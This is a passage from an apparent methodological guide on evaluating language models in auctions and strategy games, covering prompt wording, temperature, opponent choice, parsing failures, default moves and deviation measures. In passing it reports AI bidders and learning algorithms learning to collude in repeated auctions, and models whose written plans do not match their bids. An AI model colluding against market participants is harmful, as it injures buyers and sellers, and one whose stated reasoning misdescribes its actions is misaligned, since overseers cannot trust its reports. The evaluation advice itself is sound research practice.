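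That explanation fits the results, but in the clock auction the agent also answers a series of yes-or-no questions instead of giving a number, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two changes.

In a parallel test, four students each rank four schools with one seat apiece. Every student applies to their first choice, each school provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the rest, and rejected students apply to their next choice until nobody is rejected. Ranking the schools honestly is a dominant strategy, but the models put between 1% and 8% of school pairs in the wrong order, with an average of 4.2%.

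A step-by-step version asked students whether a particular school was their favourite among those left. The recorded ranking error fell to zero for all four models, but this is misleading because a student who accepts the first offer reveals no ranking to check. When the researchers checked every decision, Claude had erred in 16 of 194 and Gemma in 3 of 210. Changing the response format may also change which mistakes are visible, so evaluators should score both formats in the same unit before calling one easier.

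### The wording of the rules

Changing only the text around a sealed second-price bid also affected the scores. The table shows the average absolute distance between bid and value, pooled across the four models. The starting figures differ slightly because the treatments belonged to separate batches.

| Text added to the prompt | Error without it (dollars) | Error with it (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
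| Your bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | 3.20 | 1.95 |
| The outcomes of winning and losing, laid out as two paths | 3.20 | 1.29 |
| Consider the worst case for each possible bid | 3.24 | 3.07 |
| What do you expect the others to do? | 3.16 | 3.93 |
| What do the others think you will do? | 3.16 | 3.87 |
| All bidders are rational, and all of them know it | 3.16 | 2.13 |

The two most helpful explanations both include the fact that makes honest bidding safe. The questions about opponents draw attention to something that doesn't affect the right answer. When given these questions, the models wrote more about rivals and bid further from their values. The statement that everyone is rational also concerns opponents, but it is an exception. It goes on to ask which strategy all rational bidders would converge on, which may have steered the models towards the textbook solution.

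School matching produced the same pattern. A short note telling students that a rejection only redirects their application cut the ranking error from 4.2% to 0.2%. Asking students to think one step ahead raised it to 7.8%, and asking what others believed about them raised it to 9.1%. The last question affected Gemma most, raising its error from 2.6% to 14.3%.

The evidence for individual rows is weaker than it looks from the averages. The effects of the two helpful explanations are statistically significant if the comparisons are treated as chosen in advance, but they narrowly miss the 5% threshold after correcting for all twenty treatments. They are also not significant in a stricter test that treats each model as one observation, though with only four models that test has very little power.

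These findings concern games with a dominant strategy. In a first-price auction, a bidder does need to predict its rivals, so prompting it to think about them might help.

### Stated reasoning and actual bids

Agents in *Engineering Simplicity* wrote a short plan before every bid. The paper used keyword rules to search 21,990 of these plans for eighteen features, such as a correct statement of who pays what.

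When a plan named an amount, the bid that followed almost always matched it. The most common plan was to bid just below one's value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense in a first-price auction but gains nothing in a second-price one. GPT-4o announced this kind of plan about equally often whether the winner paid the first, second or third-highest bid.

The treatments that improved the bids did not improve the plans. Telling agents that their bid does not set the price reduced the average error by about 40%, but none of the 600 plans written under that treatment repeated the idea. Under the worst-case prompt, the share of plans that discussed worst cases rose from 2% to 43%, while the bids barely changed. Someone grading only the plans would therefore have chosen the worst-case prompt over the one that reduced the error.

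The models may still have understood the point, because the plans were only about 70 words long, keyword rules miss paraphrases, and a second language model that relabelled a sample agreed only moderately with the rules. An evaluator should score the bid and use the explanation to diagnose mistakes. For example, if a plan applies first-price logic to a second-price auction, the evaluator can identify a mistake that would not be clear from the bid alone.

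### More capable models

An appendix repeats the exercise with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the standard rules, their average error in the sealed second-price auction was 0.03 dollars. Neither the helpful explanations nor a description of the sealed bid as a clock reduced this error, because it was already close to zero.

Some models did make errors under one rewording, which called the highest rival bid the "price to win" and stated that a bidder who beat this price would pay it. These are exactly the second-price rules, but Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to 8.7 dollars. In 145 plans, it derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction and bid two thirds of its value. The derivation was correct for a first-price auction, so a grader who checked only the mathematics would have passed it. Gemini 2.5 Flash made smaller errors, and the two GPT-5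 models made none.

The first-price auction is no longer much harder. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a September 2026 revision of the auction study described earlier, reports errors as a percentage of the average equilibrium bid. In the first-price auction with private values, GPT-5 mini's error was 0.08%, compared with 24 to 28% for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

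A simple auction with private values can therefore still reveal a weak model or a confusing prompt, but it cannot rank strong models, because their errors are all close to zero. Common values might separate them better, since GPT-5 mini's error was still about 30% in the first-price auction with a common value. However, some of that error comes from the benchmark if the models were scored with the equilibrium formula in the paper's appendix. The item was worth between 20 and 29, and each bidder's estimate was off by up to 20 in either direction. For an estimate of 49, the formula gives a bid of about 34, which is more than the item could be worth.

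### Goals and attitudes to risk

Shah and colleagues now tell each bidder that it has one opportunity to bid and should maximise its expected profit. They removed their earlier instruction to explore risky strategies from this baseline, so that instruction can no longer explain a low bid.

Giving an agent a personality as well as a goal can make it bid much worse. In *Engineering Simplicity*, telling models to be risk-averse raised the average error from 3.20 to 4.71 dollars, and telling Claude 3.5 Haiku to be risk-seeking led it to bid an average of 8.40 dollars above its value. No attitude to risk justifies either change in a second-price auction with private values, so the models followed the assigned personality at the expense of the stated goal. Prompt wording also changed how often models bluffed in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) and how much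 bidders earned in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024).

The goal in the prompt should match the quantity the evaluator reports. Müller and Müller told their agents to maximise expected score in Cattle Trade but ranked them with a rating that depends on finishing ahead of the others, so following the instruction well can lower an agent's rank. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a higher median score than a scripted agent (3,930 against 3,550) but ranked below it because it won fewer games.

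### Temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of each word is. At zero, the model gives nearly the same answer whenever it receives the same prompt.

In most auctions the benchmark is a single bid for each value, so the agent does not need to randomise. Shah and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5. Rerunning GPT-4o at 0.1 and 1.0 did not change their conclusions about which formats were harder. Even at 0.5, about 40% of the sealed-bid plans in *Engineering Simplicity* were exact duplicates of another plan by the same model for the same value and treatment. Repeating a prompt therefore adds less information than the number of replies suggests.

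Temperature matters more in games where a good player must be unpredictable. In matching pennies, two players each choose a side; one wins if the choices match and the other if they differ. Unequal prizes move the equilibrium away from an even split. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reports that a higher temperature moved the frequency of each choice towards one half, whatever the equilibrium was. In a version where the equilibrium frequency of "left" was 12.5%, Gemma 4 went from 28.1% to 31.7%, further from the equilibrium. Nvidia's Nemotron started far on the opposite side of one half from the equilibrium, so the same shift cut its error from 36.7 to 29.8 percentage points, although the added noise had not improved its strategy.

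Small changes in temperature near zero can also matter. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) compares temperatures of 0 and 0.2 in small poker games. Measures of the models' beliefs changed by less than 0.05, but in the simplest game, the share of OLMo's play classed as "state-blind" (roughly, ignoring the situation) fell from 100% to zero. Too high a temperature produces unusable replies. In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025), the variety of moves peaked at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0. Above that range, both the variety and the share of games that the program could read declined.

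An evaluation of a product should use the temperature the product uses, if it has one. An evaluator making a claim about a model in general should repeat at least part of the experiment at a second temperature. Some models don't allow this. OpenAI's interface for GPT-5 mini, for example, ignores the temperature setting. Researchers who run open-weight models themselves have other choices to make, including the model's size and quantisation (storing its weights with less precision). *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found no systematic effect of quantisation once size was held fixed.

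### One round or a shared history

In the experiment with Andy, Betty and Charles, agents played fifteen rounds and kept a history of earlier rounds. The revised study by Shah and colleagues uses single auctions with no feedback, because learning from a history in the prompt is unreliable. Shah and colleagues tested repeated sealed-bid auctions separately and found no meaningful learning.

A single round measures what the agent can work out from the rules. A series of rounds also measures whether it can learn, but only if the feedback is informative. For example, a bidder with a value of 60 in a three-bidder first-price auction should bid 40 against equilibrium rivals, but that bid wins only 36% of the time. After one loss, the agent may wrongly conclude that 40 was too low.

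*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reduces this kind of noise with a design borrowed from an experiment with people. Each bid by a model counts in ten consecutive auctions against two computerised rivals, and the model receives feedback only after all ten. A bid of 40 would win between three and four of those auctions on average. Three of the five models reproduced the human result being tested, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini did not.

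The content of the feedback also affects later bids. Suppose the bidder with a value of 60 bids 40, loses, and learns that the winner paid 45. It has missed a profit of 15, so it has a reason to bid more next time. If it wins with 40 and learns that the next bid was 25, it has a reason to bid less. A program that reports only one of these facts biases the agent's later bids upward or downward.

An evaluator comparing two versions of an agent can mistake a difference in memory for a difference in skill. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (2026) guards against this by giving the old and new versions the same memory in each paired comparison. Archived opponents get a fixed, neutral memory. The agents start with a deliberately wrong rule, bidding 90% of value when the benchmark is 75%, so researchers can see whether experience moves the bids towards the benchmark.

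### Planning and reflection

Many evaluations have the agent do more than make decisions. It may also keep notes, write a plan or review the last round. In *PieArena* (2026), twelve models negotiated against copies of themselves, first without help, then with a running record of the state of the talks, and finally with a planning step as well. The record alone significantly improved the results of three models, and six improved when planning was added. Most of the others, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, were already strong.

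With such help, the score depends on both the model and the surrounding program, so an evaluator interested in the model should also report a run without the help. Longer deliberation does not guarantee better play. In Cattle Trade, Müller and Müller found two Gemini models at the top of the language-model ranking, one writing about 1,500 tokens (word fragments) per call and the other about 80.

### Choosing the opponents

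The three-bidder first-price auction shows how much the opponents alone can change a result. The table shows one bidder who values the item at 60 and always bids 40.

| How each of the two rivals bids | Chance that 40 wins | Average profit from 40 | Best bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of its value (equilibrium) | 36% | 7.2 | 40 |
| Its full value | 16% | 3.2 | 40 |
| At random between 0 and 100 | 16% | 3.2 | 40 |
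| Half its value | 64% | 12.8 | 40 |
| At random between 0 and its own value | 59% | 11.8 | about 31 |

In the first four rows, each rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum $m$. The bid of 40 therefore beats both rivals with probability $(40/m)^2$, and the best bid is two thirds of the bidder's value. The average profit from bidding 40 still ranges from 3.2 to 12.8, depending on $m$. An observer who sees only the bids also cannot distinguish rivals who bid their full values from rivals who bid at random up to 100, although only the first group follows a rule.

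The last row shows why "random" needs a definition. A rival that picks a random number up to its own value bids low more often. It bids below $b$ with probability

$$\frac{b}{100}\left(1+\ln\frac{100}{b}\right).$$

Squaring this for two rivals and multiplying by $60-b$ gives the expected profit, which peaks at a bid of about 31. That bid earns 13.1, compared with 11.8 for the equilibrium bid.

In self-play, an agent bids against copies of the same model. The copies are equally strong opponents, and the setup fairly represents a market in which everyone uses the same product. But average profit is a poor measure of skill in self-play. Three copies that each bid half their value earn an average of 12.5 each, while three equilibrium bidders earn 8.3. The copies earn more because they all bid too little, and any one of them could gain at high values by bidding differently. Copies may also make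 similar choices. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that in coordination games, copies made the same choice more often at the lowest temperatures, which helped when the aim was to agree and hurt when it was to differ.

Games between different models show which one does better against those particular opponents, but not how well any of them plays in absolute terms. Each agent's behaviour may also depend on which opponents it faces. In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, Lu varied the mix of agent types in beauty contests and found that this changed how quickly guesses converged on the equilibrium.

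**Scripted opponents.** If ordinary code plays the equilibrium for all the rivals, as in EconArena's test with hard-coded players, the equilibrium bid is also the best reply. This setup doesn't test adaptation, because the rivals have no weakness to exploit. A deliberately flawed script does. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* has its models play rock-paper-scissors against two bots that follow a simple pattern after each result 80% of the time. An equilibrium player would choose each option a third of the time and gain nothing from the pattern, so profit above zero is evidence that the model has learned about its opponent.

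Capable agents should easily beat a random player, so it serves as a minimum test. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), three leading models beat a random opponent in every game of Connect Four but lost to a tree-search program, which simulates many continuations before each move, after making only about ten moves per game. Testing against only one of these opponents would have given a false picture of the models' skill.

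Baselines can differ greatly in strength. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) tested three programs in ten board games, always against two language models. Random play scored 0.8% on the arena's main measure, a hand-written scoring rule 10.0% and tree search 44.6%. Depending on which program served as the baseline, a paper could truthfully report that its models beat it easily or struggled against it. The tree search also had direct access to the game's simulator, which gave it information-processing advantages that the models lacked.

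In auctions, a bidder that always bids its value is the strongest benchmark in the second-price format and a very weak one in the first-price format. Learning algorithms, which try different bids and shift towards those that earn more, are a more demanding benchmark over many rounds. They are not a benchmark for competitive behaviour, though, because they can learn to collude in the repeated first-price auction used in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, as they do in pricing games.

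### Common values and simulated people

*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* (ICLR 2026) has ChatGPT and DeepSeek bid in common-value auctions against scripted rivals, some of which simulate human bidders while others play the equilibrium.

Both models departed systematically from the equilibrium. When their estimates of the item's worth were high, they shaded their bids too little and suffered the winner's curse. When their estimates were low, they did not allow enough for the chance that these were too low. Feedback about earlier outcomes reduced the winner's curse, whereas Shah's bidders did not learn from repeated auctions. One plausible reason is that overpaying for a common-value item produces a visible loss, while a bidder who shades too much in a private-value auction often just fails to win.

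The study also examined what the other bidders should do. Against aggressive language models, the equilibrium strategy was sometimes no longer the best reply. The number of bidders and the uncertainty about the item's worth made this problem worse.

Programs stood in for human bidders, so the evidence about people is indirect. If real bidders behave differently from these programs, the best reply to a mixed market of people and models will differ too.

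### Scripts that beat language models

Cattle Trade, a 242-game benchmark by Müller and Müller, shows how scripted agents can help when the optimal strategy is unknown. Four players auction and trade animal cards over 50 to 60 turns. A player's final score is the total value of their complete four-card sets multiplied by the number of sets. Some money cards are worth zero, so a player can bluff by offering worthless cards face down.

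Three scripts served as opponents. TrackerAgent records every revealed card, estimates how much money each rival has and bids just above that estimate. SetRaceAgent tries to complete sets, and EconomyAgent limits its spending. The seven language models ran with little reasoning, at a temperature of 0.1 and with a notepad that they updated each turn.

TrackerAgent ranked above six of the seven models and SetRaceAgent above five. In the clearest comparison, one language model faced three scripts in each of 168 games, so a player of average strength would win about 25% of the time.

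| Model | Wins against three scripts |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 10.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.0% |

The seventh model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played only four games against the scripts. The others did worst against two copies of TrackerAgent and best against two copies of EconomyAgent. With 28 games per model, the order in the middle of the table is uncertain, but the gap between top and bottom is far too large to be due to luck.

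The bidding format can also affect which failures appear. The logged auctions ended only when every bidder passed in the same round, so the highest bidder could keep raising its own bid. DeepSeek once went from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds with nobody bidding against it. This may have been confusion about whose bid was leading, or an attempt to deter rivals who might return. A rule barring the leading bidder from raising would have prevented this behaviour, which is one of the most striking failures in the data.

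The scripts never bid more money than they had, while most of the models occasionally did. But the scripts received the game state as structured data and calculated exactly, whereas the models had to extract the same facts from text and keep track of them. Giving the models an up-to-date table of cards and cash, plus a calculator, would show how much of the gap comes from strategy rather than errors in tracking and arithmetic.

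## Recording moves and catching failed responses

An evaluation scores the moves recorded in its data file, which may include some the model didn't choose. In Shah and colleagues' auctions, each bidder puts its action between tags, a fixed text-matching rule extracts it, and the program then works out the result. An error can occur at any of these steps.

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The model writes its answer | It reaches the output limit before giving a move |
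| The program looks for the move | It finds none, or picks the wrong number |
| The program checks the rules | The move is illegal |
| The program deals with a failure | It fills in a default move and keeps no record of doing so |
| The analysis code computes results | It reads missing data as zero |

### Answers that never arrive

Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and the tokens they use for this count towards the output limit even when the researcher cannot see them. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, this can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. If the model reaches the limit before it finishes, the response has the status "incomplete" and may contain no visible text. The guide recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first.

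A token limit can also lower the quality of the moves that models return. The models in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* choose a bid from a short menu, so a calculator can find the best one. With a limit of 768 tokens, six small models closed between 42% and 85% of the gap between their bids without reasoning and the calculator's bids. Five of the six also ran with a limit of 4,096 tokens and closed 91% to 100% of the gap. For four of those five, the longer runs cost about a cent or less per decision.

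Phi-4-mini-reasoning, the weakest of the six models, had a different problem. The program asked for its final answer without first adding the marker that ends the model's reasoning. When the reasoning included a choice, that choice was the best bid 94% of the time, but the recorded answer was the best bid only 55% of the time. Adding the marker raised the share of the gap closed from 42% to 84%. An evaluator can check for this error by comparing recorded answers with the choices stated in the reasoning. The two matched in 57% of cases for this model and in at least 96% for the three Qwen models.

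### A silent model that bid perfectly

Mateo Pechon-Elkins and Jon Chun found several of these failures in their own benchmark, which they released in early 2026. They later corrected it against the raw transcripts in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. Seven models played 1,855 games of five kinds: a bluffing game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a clue-giving game, a game where two players try to say the same word, and a first-price auction. The auction had two bidders with values from 0 to 100, so the equilibrium bid was half the bidder's value.

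The program allowed 1,024 tokens per response. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from Moonshot, often used them all before answering and returned nothing. The code then filled in a fixed move: defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, claiming the lowest number in the bluffing game, or making the equilibrium bid in the auction. The code supplied the bid in 88.8% of Kimi K2's auction rows, so the model looked almost perfectly rational even though it had mostly not answered.

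The three-bidder auction shows how much the default matters. Suppose an agent bids its full value whenever it answers, but answers only 11.2% of the time, regardless of its value. The benchmark bid is two thirds of the agent's value, so each real bid is too high by a third of that value, or 16.7 on average.

| Treatment of the missing bids | Average absolute deviation |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 16.7 |
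| Fill in the equilibrium bid | 1.9 |
| Fill in a bid of zero | 31.5 |

The agent's answers are the same in all three rows.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun then built a validity mask, which marks a move as valid only if it matches the move recoverable from the raw response. The next table gives the percentage of valid moves.

| Model | Clues | Bluffing | Prisoner's dilemma | Auction | Same word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
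| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 76 | 14 | 99 | 100 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35 | 81 | 77 | did not play | 18 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14 | under 1 | 22 | 11 | 17 |

GPT-5-mini answered every time in the auction but almost never in the bluffing game, so a single failure rate per model would have hidden its failures in the bluffing game. The auction program also recorded some bids wrongly. When it could not read a response in the expected format, it took the first number in the text as the bid. If a bidder wrote that its value was 73 and it would bid 36.5, the program would record a bid of 73. This rule overwrote between 1% and 11% of the bids of Claude Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0.

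### Ratings that rested on missing answers

In the first release, 78% of Kimi K2's responses in the prisoner's dilemma were empty, and the code recorded each one as a defection. These defections scored well because the models that answered cooperated in at least 85% of rounds, and defecting against a cooperator earns 5 points while the cooperator gets nothing. Kimi K2 scored 1,886 in this game, its best, compared with 1,566 for the runner-up, and had the highest average rating of the seven models. Its recorded cooperation fell from 77% to 5% over the game, which the first release described as strategic timing. Pechon-Elkins and Chun later withdrew the whole profile of Kimi K2, including a fitted rationality parameter on which it alone had appeared strategic.

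The default had the opposite effect in the bluffing game, where claiming the lowest number usually loses. Kimi K2 and GPT-5-mini came last, with ratings of 1,187 and 1,258. This kind of rating transfers points from losers to winners. The other five models averaged about 1,618, well above the starting level of 1,500, partly because they had beaten opponents that were not answering.

The first release also reported a correlation of −0.95 between ratings for giving clues and ratings for bluffing, which would mean that models good at one tended to be bad at the other. But only four models had enough valid moves in both games, too few to tell whether the two ratings are related.

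The same-word game could not have ranked the models even with perfect data, because both players always received the same score. Every game was therefore a draw, and every rating stayed at 1,500. The data was also flawed, since about a third of the recorded words were not real choices. The parser had picked up "word" from unfinished responses, and it was the second most common word on which players appeared to agree.

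### A bluffing target for a different game

In the bluffing game, each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least that high. The player with the higher claim earns 3 points, and if the claims are equal, each player earns 1. A player who challenges a bluff gains 4 points, and the bluffer loses 4. A player who challenges an honest claim loses 2 points, and the other player gains 2.

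If a claim is a bluff with probability $p$, challenging it earns on average

$$4p-2(1-p),$$

which is zero when $p=\tfrac13$. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun computed, players with a 1 or a 2 always bluff, and together they spread their claims evenly over the numbers 3 to 6. Everyone else is honest. Two of the six secret numbers lead to bluffs, so a third of the claims at each level are bluffs and a challenge gains nothing on average.

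The benchmark measured how often players bluffed when their number was 3 or lower. In equilibrium, players with a 1 or a 2 bluff and players with a 3 do not, so the correct target is 2/3. The first release set the target at 0.340, which came from a simplified model with payoffs that the program never used.

Empty answers made the first release's incorrect equilibrium bluffing rate look right. The release reported a bluffing rate of 0.353 in the last two rounds and concluded that the models had come within 4% of equilibrium. But its data included default claims recorded for empty answers, which never counted as bluffs and so lowered the rate. Among valid moves, the models bluffed at a rate of about 0.515, well short of the correct rate of 2/3.

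Evaluators can prevent this mistake by running the equilibrium solver on the same code that the agents play, as *Instrumenting Failure* does for each of its games. They should then check that no player can gain by deviating from the solution. The old target would have failed this check, because the best reply to the strategy behind it would have gained about 1.05 points a round.

### A rewording effect that came from missing data

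Pechon-Elkins and Chun also tested whether the description of the bluffing game mattered. They replaced the original text with a formal version and a minimal one, and had Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini each play ten games against copies of themselves under each description. In the first release, they reported that Claude Haiku's bluffing rate fell from 0.59 to zero under the new wordings.

Of the 1,200 moves, 1,199 were valid. But the files for the reworded games lacked a field that the analysis code needed, so the code found no observations and reported a bluffing rate of 0.0 instead of a missing value. After the correction, Claude Haiku's rate stayed near 0.59 under every wording, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 0.08 to between 0.65 and 0.67. The original conclusion was therefore wrong for Claude Haiku, although wording did have a large effect on GPT-4o-mini. Ten games per condition are enough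 to show the direction of a change this large, but not its exact size.

### Unreadable and illegal moves

Parsing failures also vary by model and task. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a text-matching rule failed to find an answer in 0.1% of the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model's responses to easy multiple-choice science questions and 21.2% of its responses to graduate-level ones. Researchers can check a parser by reading a sample of responses themselves. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports a manual check of 500 responses, in which the parser extracted an answer from 98.7% of them, with a false-positive rate of 0.9%.

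An illegal move differs from an unreadable response because the program can tell which move the model chose. *LLM CHESS* (2025) counts the two separately. Of 76 models, 54 had games that ended abnormally, mainly because the program could not identify an action in the model's response. The researchers discarded and reran games interrupted by connection problems, which makes sense because a lost connection is not evidence about the model.

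Without this separation, a benchmark can count interface failures as weak strategy. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tests models on Chinese chess. In a setting that limited what the models could observe, Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 forfeited 310 and 313 of their 357 games before playing a move, so those losses don't measure how well either model would have played.

One remedy is to offer only legal moves. In *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), two small models answered in free text, and about 98% of their decisions were malformed or illegal. Restricting them to legal moves eliminated these errors, but the models still played worse than a program choosing among the same moves at random. The restriction revealed the weak strategy behind the formatting errors. The free-text failure rate still matters if the final product will have to write its own moves.

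### Retries and defaults

Many programs prompt the model again after a failed response. At a temperature of zero, the same prompt will probably produce the same failure. At higher temperatures, retrying with the same output limit favours attempts in which the model reasoned briefly. The program often adds the rejected move and an error message to the transcript, which changes the agent's prompt. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) cites earlier tests with small models on tool use and program repair, in which such a record made the model more likely to repeat the failed action. Evaluators should therefore report the retry rule and the number of retries.

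If the retries fail too, the program should record a missing move. Affonso excludes unreadable answers and does not fill in replacements. Failure rates were below 1% for every model. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) treats truncated answers as invalid and stops for review after three truncations in a row on the same item.

Some games cannot continue without a move, so a failed response has to be replaced. The agent in *PokerSkill* (2026) takes the most conservative option available, which happens in fewer than 0.1% of hands. The poker program in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces illegal actions with a call where possible and otherwise a fold. This can turn an illegal raise into a milder move, which matters because the study is about risk. The program saves the requested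 action and every retry, so a later analyst can undo the substitution.

### Marking and excluding invalid moves

For each decision, the evaluator needs the prompt, the complete raw response, why the response ended, the extracted move, the move the program used and the number of retries. With these, anyone can rebuild the validity mask. Useful categories for failed responses are truncated, empty, unreadable, illegal and connection failure. If the program rounds a bid such as Andy's 36.5 to a whole dollar, it should keep the original number and record the change.

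Excluding invalid moves can bias the remaining data, because models fail more often in some situations than in others. In *LUDOBENCH* (2026), which uses the board game Ludo, Qwen-Plus made illegal moves 4% of the time overall but 43% of the time when the dice would carry a piece past the finish. Dropping its illegal moves would leave these positions underrepresented. In an auction, the evaluator should check whether failures are more common at high or low values, and rerun the missing decisions with a higher output limit.

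Missing moves could distort a measured bluffing rate. Suppose a program requests 100 moves, 80 are valid, and 40 of those are bluffs. The bluffing rate is 50% among valid moves, but it could be anywhere from 40% to 60% across all 100, depending on what the other 20 would have been.

One failed bid also affects the other bidders' results. If three bidders each fail independently 10% of the time, only $0.9^3$, or about 73%, of rounds have three valid bids. Suppose the program ignores a missing bid and sells to one of the other two bidders, who each bid two thirds of their value. The higher of their two values averages 66.7, so expected revenue is 44.4 instead of 50, even though both played the three-bidder equilibrium. The evaluator should therefore exclude any round with a failed bid when computing revenue or profit.

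Over several rounds, a default move can also influence what the other agents do later. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) studied models that revise their estimates after seeing those of other models. When a model failed, the program reused its previous estimate. The main analysis excluded these reused estimates, but other models had already reacted to them. Including them did not change the main classifications for the task concerned. Evaluators should likewise report results both as recorded and with invalid moves excluded, because a difference between the two would mean that the defaults account for part of the finding.

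### Testing the pipeline with scripted agents

Before paying for any model calls, the evaluator can replace the models with scripts whose scores are known in advance. The scripts should return text in the format expected of a model, so the test covers the parser as well as the scoring. For the three-bidder first-price auction, the correct results over many rounds are as follows.

| What all three scripts return | Average signed deviation | Average revenue |
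|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of value | 0 | 50 |
| Full value | +16.7 | 75 |
| Half of value | −8.3 | 37.5 |
| Empty text | no score, 100% invalid | no result |

The average value is 50, so bidding the full value is too high by an average of one third of 50, and bidding half the value is too low by an average of one sixth of 50. The revenue figures are the same fractions of 75, the average highest value.

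The script that returns nothing is the most important test, because it would have immediately exposed the default bid in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's auction. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar fault in a test of airline customer service. Some requests were deliberately impossible, and an empty response to them counted as a success. An agent that always returned nothing scored 38%, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

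Other scripts should return awkward text, such as a sentence that mentions the value before the bid, a bid above the permitted maximum, or an answer that stops halfway. The same scripts can test the analysis code. If a script that bluffed half the time had played under all three descriptions of the bluffing game, the analysis would have reported a bluffing rate near 50% for the original description and zero for the other two.

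## Comparing bids with the benchmark strategy

Most evaluations of language-model bidders report how far the bids were from a benchmark. An evaluator can summarise those distances in several ways, and the choice of summary can change which agent appears to have played better.

In the table, $b$ is a bid, $v$ is the bidder's value and $b^*$ is the benchmark bid for that value. Sums run over all $n$ bids.

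| Measure | Formula | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Signed deviation | $\frac1n\sum(b-b^*)$ | Overbids and underbids cancel |
| Absolute deviation | $\frac1n\sum\lvert b-b^*\rvert$ | Direction of the error |
| Root-mean-square deviation | $\sqrt{\frac1n\sum(b-b^*)^2}$ | A few large errors can dominate |
| Deviation as a share of value | $\frac1n\sum\frac{b-b^*}{v}$ | Exaggerates errors at low values |
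| Share within a tolerance $t$ | Fraction of bids with $\lvert b-b^*\rvert\le t$ | Size of the misses |
| Slope | $\beta$ in the best-fitting line $b=\alpha+\beta v$ | A fixed markup on every bid |
| Kendall's tau | (Pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs | Everything except order |

For Kendall's tau, a pair of bids is in the right order if the higher bid goes with the higher value. An agent whose bids always rise with its value scores 1.

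Suppose three agents each bid at the same four values in the three-bidder first-price auction, where the benchmark is two thirds of the value.

| | Value 30 | Value 45 | Value 60 | Value 90 | Signed | Absolute | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | | | |
| Agent A | 10 | 20 | 50 | 70 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Agent B | 22 | 32 | 42 | 62 | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent C | 20 | 30 | 40 | 80 | +5 | 5 | 10 |

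Agent A misses by 10 every time, but its signed deviation is zero because two underbids cancel two overbids. Agent C makes only one mistake, yet it ties with A on the root-mean-square measure because squaring gives large errors more weight. Agent B's slope is two thirds, as in equilibrium, although all its bids are too high. Kendall's tau is 1 for all three agents.

Positive and negative deviations also cancel in real data. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Claude 3.5 Haiku's signed deviation in the second-price auction was only about −$0.50, and laying out the outcomes of winning and losing did not improve it. But the absolute deviation fell from $2.02 to $1.11 because the bids became less scattered around value. Averaging over models can also hide effects. The worst-case prompt seemed to have no effect on average, but Claude and Gemma improved under it while Gemini and GPT-4o got worse.

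The share of bids close to value can fall even when the average error also falls. In the 2026 revision of their study, Shah and colleagues described a sealed second-price auction to Claude 3.5 Haiku as a simulated clock. With this description, the model's average absolute error fell from 8.1% to 7.1% of the average value, but the share of its bids within 2% of value also fell, from 28% to 7%. The signed deviation went from +2.2% to −4.2%, as the model switched from overbidding to bidding slightly below value almost every time.

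Dividing each error by the bidder's value gives low values too much weight. With a value of 1, the first-price benchmark is 0.67, so a bidder that must bid in whole dollars and rounds up to 1 is off by a third of its value. At a value of 89, the same rounding error is 0.4% of the value. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* uses the plain ratio of bid to value, which is easy to compare with an equilibrium fraction such as two thirds.

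### GPT-4 models and people in second-price auctions

In the 2025 version of their study, Shah and colleagues apply these measures to one set of data. The bidders were GPT-4 models, and an abstract on the same project, *Evidence from the Synthetic Laboratory*, dates from 2024, so the results describe an old generation of models. In each sealed-bid format with independent private values, three bidders played 15 rounds in each of five sessions, giving 225 bids. Bids in the same session share a history, so they provide less evidence than 225 independent bids would.

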